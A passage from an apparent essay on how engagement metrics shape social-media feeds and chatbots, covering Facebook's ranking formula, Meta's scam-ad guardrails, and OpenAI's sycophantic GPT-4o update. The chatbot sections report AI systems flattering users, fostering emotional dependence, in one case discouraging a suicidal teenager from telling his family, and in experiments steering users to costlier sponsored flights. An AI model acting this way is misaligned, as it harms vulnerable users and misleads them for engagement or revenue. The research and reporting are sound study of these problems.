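Some of these witnesses had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. A party that runs nasty campaigns might prefer to blame an algorithm for them. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The internal surveys and the analysis of reshares are harder to dismiss because they came from Facebook's own researchers. They are good evidence that the weights rewarded angry posts, but much weaker evidence that the weights made whole countries angrier.

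Facebook's emoji reactions show how easily a platform can misinterpret users by counting their actions. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave reactions five times the value of a like because they suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. One reaction was an angry face, which Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use on posts they didn't like. Users who did so were unknowingly promoting those posts. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, staff proposed a lower value in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020, Facebook cut the value of the emoji to one and a half likes.

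### Which changes a company releases

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes to the formula. One part, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that the model predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that reducing this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it to other posts. She wrote in her note of the meeting that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

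This launch rule is like Spotify's, with MSI as the guardrail metric. Facebook had introduced MSI to measure whether the feed was good for people. Two years later, it would not allow a change meant to make the feed better for people if that change reduced MSI by much.

A second case from the same year is clearer because users had judged the posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), published in The New York Times, reports that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, then demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this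 second version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, and a weak demotion is still better than none. A company can also reasonably worry when people visit less, since they may be losing something they enjoy. But the team described the first results in its summary as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and gave that decrease as the reason for trying something else. Facebook acted on users' opinion of the posts only as far as it could without reducing visits.

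Short tests can mislead even a company that cares only about use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports two cases in which early results later reversed. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for some of its users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A team that looked only at the first two weeks would probably have rejected YouTube's change and approved Facebook's, and both decisions would have reduced use in the long run.

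A guardrail can also limit lost revenue directly. In November 2025, Reuters' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* described how Meta handles advertisers it suspects of fraud. In the first half of 2025, according to a document from that February, the team that vetted these advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, about $135 million out of $90 billion. Honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Meta spokesman Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

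The $135 million is about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta had estimated it earned every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk alone. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from their estimate of 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. They worried that a faster cut would upset the company's business projections. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in eighteen months.

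Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. By the earlier formula for cut-offs, this threshold treats losing an honest advertiser as nineteen times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. That is somewhat unfair to Meta, because suspects below 95% had to pay more to win ad auctions, which made fraud less profitable. Stone said that tests of these higher prices found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But Meta also earned more from each scam ad it still sold. The 0.15% does not account for the people who lost money to the ads. Anyone who clicked on a scam ad was also likely to see more of them, because Meta's software treated the click as a sign of interest.

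### Time spent at Instagram

Trials in 2026 made public some of what Meta had written about its goals. Four states brought claims in Oakland, California, under consumer-protection and children's privacy laws. The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones* reports that their exhibits include a 2016 internal email that gives Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". The article takes its headline from the title of another exhibit, an internal study of how long users aged roughly 10 to 12 keep using the app. Evidence from the 2026 trials also included a 2015 goal of raising time spent by 12% and milestones for Instagram that rose from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

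Zuckerberg answered that the company had dropped its time goals in favour of usefulness, and that the milestones were not goals. The older documents fit that account, since a company can change its goals in ten years. They fit less well with his earlier denial to Congress, which Cameron and colleagues recall, that increasing the time people spent had ever been Facebook's goal. The milestones are recent, but a forecast of 46 minutes doesn't change anyone's feed by itself. It matters if it makes it hard for a team to release a change that would reduce that time. The episodes with MSI and with posts "bad for the world" are better evidence on that question than the word "milestone", though they are from 2020 and concern Facebook.

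In a 2021 internal survey, Meta also asked 13- to 15-year-olds about a single week on the platform. Of those surveyed, 27% said they had seen bullying, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. In a separate survey, one in five teenagers said the apps made them feel worse, while 41% felt positively. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, accepted that some users struggle but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of the apps and lower well-being. He pointed to time-management tools from 2018 and the accounts for teenagers that Meta launched in 2024.

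Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, testified for the states. He has now testified in three trials against Meta, and in one of them a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable. He had emailed Meta's chief product officer about the gap between the low rates of harm the company published and what young people described. "This is a company that is incredible at taking a metric and reducing it," he told the court. By his account, Meta had the skill to reduce these harms but had not made doing so a goal.

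### A well-meaning company with the wrong measure

A company that really did optimize for usefulness instead of time spent would still have to measure usefulness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but that can see only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

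In their model, a person reads one item after another and has two selves. The forward-looking self knows whether it still wants to be there. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next before the forward-looking self can decide to leave. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while it is still interested.
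- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. At first the person is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then the interest ends but the impulsive self may carry on, for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes *W*. So

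expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected benefit is negative, the forward-looking self keeps the person away from the platform altogether.

The table works through some invented numbers, with *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
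| Posts that hold interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish posts | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| As moreish as the user will stand | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

Sessions can grow from five items to seven because the feed has become better or only because it has become more moreish, and the platform can't tell which from session length. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer as long as the user gets any benefit, so they are longest at the point where the benefit reaches zero. If the platform goes slightly further, the user quits, which will puzzle the company because engagement had been rising until then.

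Moreish content can be good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider posts that become more valuable as they become more moreish. If *v* rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with *q* still at 0.8, the user benefits most at a *p* of about 0.55, when sessions last about six items. Sessions are longest at a *p* of about 0.87, when they last twelve items and the benefit is again zero.

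The model measures well-being by what the forward-looking self wants, and not everyone will agree that an evening of silly videos counts for nothing unless one would have planned it. It also assumes that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worth it. If they are too optimistic, they could go on using a feed that leaves them worse off. The model does not show whether any real feed is closer to chips or to salad, so somebody has to ask the users.

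### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, the researchers also asked about partisanship and hostility.

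Comparing the sets separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow, which earlier studies often could not do. The table reports the differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses, all tweets | +0.47 |
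| Anger the author expresses, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks (+0.06), so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets than people wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so greater use coincided with lower satisfaction with political tweets.

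Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and partisan than the algorithm's. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who get the feed they ask for may therefore hear less from those they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed lost much of its hostility and did not show people more of their own side.

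The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated single tweets on a few days in one month, so the audit cannot show whether any of this changes people's views for long. A third feed drawn from twenty tweets also poorly approximates what a platform could do with millions. Platforms already use such answers to some extent. At the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, five of the seven platforms said they surveyed users about individual posts and trained models to predict the answers. One said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.

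### What other rankings cost in use

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first, which reduced use in the long-running tests mentioned earlier. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a 2020 experiment in which roughly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the normal ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement.

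On X (formerly Twitter), turning off the algorithm may reduce engagement less. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching the other way lowered it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

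The political effects were just as lopsided. People who moved to the algorithm shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD, while those who left it did not shift back. This was partly because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. This makes earlier studies that found no political effect when Facebook and Instagram users lost their ranked feeds less reassuring. Affective polarisation, meaning how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, did not change in either direction.

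Chronological order ignores everything the company knows about a post. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five new rankings, including three that judges had picked from a competition among researchers. A browser extension rearranged the feeds of 9,386 desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value, and a fifth added news from reliable outlets.

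With results from the five combined, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it has grown in two and a half years. These effects are small, and seven of the ten planned outcomes did not change significantly. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, which is plausible but untested. They reason that the extension could not reach phones and that publishers would adapt to the new rules, as they did to Facebook's in 2018.

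Stafford rightly notes in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms. The study's subtitle, about reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", rather obscures this, but the losses were tiny compared with those from a chronological feed. If X's ranking had already been maximising time spent, no outsider's ranking should have increased it, yet four of the five appeared to. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief, while Stray has said that the team does not know the reason. A strict guardrail on time spent would probably rule out most of these rankings on Facebook, but would allow four of them on X.

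*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses simulation to look for similar improvements that don't reduce engagement. It finds a combination of changes that increases engagement, spreads attention more widely and reduces segregation between groups. But the improvements in diversity and segregation are about a tenth as large as those from a chronological feed, which reduces engagement somewhat. If the simulation is right, companies can make modest improvements without losing engagement but would have to give some up to make larger ones.

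Users do not always like the improvements. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. In a smaller trial reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from some of 664 users for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness also increased and is the most likely explanation. Many of the hidden posts came from users' friends or their own political side, and without them users lost touch with what those people were arguing about.

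This is one study of a few hundred people, and Stray and colleagues, with many more participants, found no effect on well-being. It also doesn't justify leaving abuse alone, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite good evidence that hateful posts lead to violence against minorities, who may never see the posts. But it should make anyone cautious about assuming they know which feed would be good for people. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recommending With, Not For* that designers and business teams set the goals of recommenders, while users are mostly test subjects. In the experiments with kinder rankings, academics set the goals instead of the company. Participants could fill in surveys or uninstall the extension, but they did not choose what the new feeds would promote.

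## How user approval and return visits shape chatbots

ChatGPT users can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used those ratings to train later versions. A rating is a deliberate opinion, so it seems a better guide to what people want than a click on an angry post. But people usually rate an answer just after reading it, and a flattering answer may please them more than a helpful one.

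### How several reward signals become one score

OpenAI says it updates a model by taking one that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it uses reward signals to rate the answers the model writes.

The simplest way to combine several signals is a weighted sum, as in the ranking formula for a feed. With two signals it would be

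reward = (1 − *w*) × primary + *w* × thumbs,

where "primary" rates things like accuracy and helpfulness, "thumbs" is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and *w* is the weight on thumbs. OpenAI's account gives no formula or weights, so this is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she shouted at her flatmate about the washing-up and thinks she was right to. The chatbot could answer candidly by asking how the flatmate might see it, or flatter her by saying she had every reason to be angry.

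| Answer | Primary | Thumbs | Reward at *w* = 0.2 | Reward at *w* = 0.3 | Reward at *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer overtakes the candid one when *w* reaches one third. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Engineers who test the changes separately will therefore approve both, which raises *w* to 0.4 and puts the flattering answer first. Training then makes flattering answers more common for everyone, including people who never use the rating buttons.

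### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in the spring of 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes it, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than forty current and former employees. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

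That month Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, the default model. The engineers had several improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and they added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. They built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back daily.

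OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new version before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though a worry about flattery may have reached the decision-makers as a comment on style.

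OpenAI's managers had positive signals from users about the update, but a few people were uneasy about it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although a rival, Anthropic, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because of the user signals, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was lavishing praise on them. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

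OpenAI judged that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it was exploring ways to include public input in the model's default behaviour. A few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the A/B tests looked good.

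According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced the version it withdrew with an earlier one from late March, called GG. This made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates, including GG, were "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

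### The crises and "Code Orange"

The Times found nearly fifty cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents have sued OpenAI.

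HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of what went wrong that spring and summer. GG and the months of use around it matter more. The fifty cases that reporters found can't be used to estimate a rate, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. That figure shows how many people in a fragile state talk to ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. A change that was terrible for one person in a thousand would barely affect an average over all users, which is what an A/B test reports.

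GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions, but some users found it cold. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company goal is only indirectly connected to a reward signal, and the Times account doesn't show that anyone retrained a model to meet this one. A team can also gain daily users with a faster app or better search. But a team choosing between two candidate models will know that its managers want more daily users, and HH had won on that measure.

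### Does coming back mean that it helps?

Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company does track how many people come back each day, week or month, and treats a return visit as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

Return visits are arguably a better measure of what users gain from a chatbot than session length. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self prolongs a session, but the forward-looking self decides whether to visit at all. If people use chatbots in the same way, a return visit means that they expect to gain something, but it doesn't show how much they gain. In the earlier example, the user would come back to the moreish feed worth 0.5 just as she would to the good one worth 3.5.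 The argument also fails for anyone who keeps going back to something that has stopped doing them good.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for such people in two studies. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of the chatbot's voice mode and received 4,076 replies. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, and the rest came from a random sample. The two groups gave similar answers. Only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so and were slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed. Automated analysis of conversations showed that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

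*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the second study, a month-long trial, in full. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. People who spent longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. The link was strongest for emotional dependence.

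This does not prove that long use caused the problems. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The results for the engaging voice suggest that appeal is not always bad for people, since participants used it for longer than text but were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time.

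The trial suggests a weakness in OpenAI's metric, though. Because the researchers had asked everyone to come back every day, a count of daily users would have barely distinguished among the 981 participants. Minutes of use, which OpenAI says it does not use to measure success, tracked who was becoming dependent.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing cause and effect, because they controlled how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction. 2,028 British adults each talked to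 one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Psychologists distinguish liking a thing from wanting it, and over the month signs of wanting grew while the warmer versions lost most of their lead in liking. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose, and it rose faster with the warmer versions, which also left people keener to seek AI companionship in future. People didn't rate the warmer versions as more helpful, and four weeks with them made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

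For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together, which is what OpenAI would hope for. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows the second pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters.

The experiment measured sadness and intentions, and because its volunteers were paid and followed a schedule, it can't show who would have come back unprompted. The warm versions didn't make people measurably worse off, so a sceptic could call them a harmless pastime. Still, both groups, the 45% and the 23%, would probably look like satisfied customers in a chart of daily users. To tell them apart, a company would have to ask people over several weeks whether they still enjoyed the conversations and whether the conversations were doing them any good.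 The fading appeal of the warm versions suggests that a first impression, roughly what a thumbs-up records, overstates how much people will like such a chatbot later.

### Experiments with flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether people prefer flattery from chatbots and whether it changes what they do. They first measured how common it is. Across eleven leading models, the chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided that the writer had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

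They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed their behaviour, and half got one that disapproved of it. The table gives the first group's ratings relative to the second's.

| Outcome after one conversation | Flattering chatbot compared with disapproving one |
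|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for such questions | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and often described it as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, people who believed the advice came from a human were influenced as much as those who knew it came from AI.

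Given these numbers, a company that trained on ratings, or picked the version with the most return visits, would choose the flattering chatbot. Like the residents of streets that Waze uses as shortcuts, the friend or relative on the other side of the user's quarrel is affected but not counted by either measure, because they aren't the one rating the chatbot's answers or returning to it.

The study's weak point is its comparison chatbot, which tells people they behaved unacceptably. Some of the difference may come from that criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral answers as approval.

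In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. Two of the researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also worked on the earlier study. They used a second pass to remove any leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies, and the effects on quarrels mostly disappeared. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering version did not make them blame the other person more or consider the other side less than the neutral version did. These outcomes are not quite the same as willingness to apologise, but they suggest that much of the difference found in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving chatbot.

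Other effects appeared over three weeks in a trial with 1,364 Americans. By the end, participants with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people and their emotional well-being was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics where validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

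Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots and asked which they would like to go on talking to. After three short exchanges with each, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Some users complain about flattery unprompted. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that many ChatGPT users were merely irritated by the compliments, while about 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction, with isolated people and those with mental health problems most at risk.

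### The users who fought for GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o, an agreeable chatbot. Some users protested and asked for it back, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers. He said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February.

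Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that thousands of messages about GPT-4o then flooded the live chat of a podcast featuring Altman, and that some people tried to rebuild the model on their own computers. "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it," one of them wrote, comparing its "I love you" with that of other models. According to OpenAI, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users, but the Times account reports hundreds of millions a day, which would make the number several times larger. The share was also low partly because OpenAI had limited the model to paying users.

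The campaign to save GPT-4o is a hard case for anyone who thinks affected people should have a say in what an AI system is for. The community behind it knew the product very well and said clearly what it wanted. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help people who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent to practise social skills, and that for some users losing it would be like losing a friend. But GPT-4o was also the model behind the crises of 2025, and the people it had harmed most, some of whom had died, were unlikely to join the campaign.

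The protest is good evidence that the retirement hurt people, but not that the model was good for them, because people who had come to depend on it would have protested just as hard. The survey by Phang and colleagues had already found that the heaviest users were a little more upset by changes in a chatbot's personality.

Companies may be able to give such users some of what they asked for. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the chatbot's answers separately from the verdict. People's belief that they were in the right depended on whether the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and a warm tone made no difference. A company could therefore keep the warmth and drop the automatic approval. OpenAI moved in this direction by letting users of its newer models adjust warmth and enthusiasm, but the protesters said it wasn't the same. Warmth also has drawbacks, since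 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues it was enough to increase attachment, and a moderate amount increased it most.

OpenAI's stated test for retiring the model was the number of people using it. That number doesn't measure how much the remaining users would lose or how many of them were in danger. A better process would have considered both and consulted people who had been harmed, or their families, as well as current users.

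### Advertising

A flat-fee subscriber brings in the same money whether she visits once a week or ten times a day, and the company has to pay for the computing power her extra visits use. With advertising, each visit can bring in money. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had once dismissed ads in ChatGPT as a "last resort". OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026, four days before it retired GPT-4o.

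OpenAI published its rules for ads in ChatGPT in January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads appear only on the free version and the cheapest subscription, which costs $8 a month in the US. Under the rules, ads do not influence answers, they are labelled and kept separate from them, and advertisers do not see conversations. No ads run near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in the accounts of users who say they are under 18 or seem to be. OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

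The argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't pay. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its plan to run ads, accepts that advertising revenue can help make the most powerful tools available to people who can't pay. But in an essay reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she worries that OpenAI's principles will erode as Facebook's did. She points to reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. The company has promised not to optimise for time spent, but that promise does not rule out targeting daily use.

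Ads had reached eight more countries by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company chooses each ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals of ads. That is mildly reassuring about labelled ads below an answer. It would be much weaker evidence that the answers were sound, because people don't lose trust over bias they fail to notice, and Cheng's participants trusted the flattering chatbot more.

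In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment on sponsored chatbot answers, instructing a model to work ads into its replies lowered its scores by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks. But a benchmark of general ability would not detect whether a model steers users towards a more expensive plane ticket. Wu and colleagues tested this directly by gently nudging 23 models towards a sponsor. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

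*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats that work on twelve models and tests four prompts a user could type to avoid sponsored recommendations. The best prompt cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. It is easy to use, but it only helps people who suspect that they need it.

These experiments show what models will do when instructed, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI gives such instructions, and it has promised not to. Press reports in December 2025 had suggested that its models could give priority to sponsored content, and PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* presents the promise of independent answers as a reply to them. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach of this promise, and the company's usual tests might miss one too. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel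 agents, explains that an A/B test records whether the traveller booked, so a message that finds her a better hotel and one that steers her to a worse hotel with a higher commission can produce the same result.

### Teenagers

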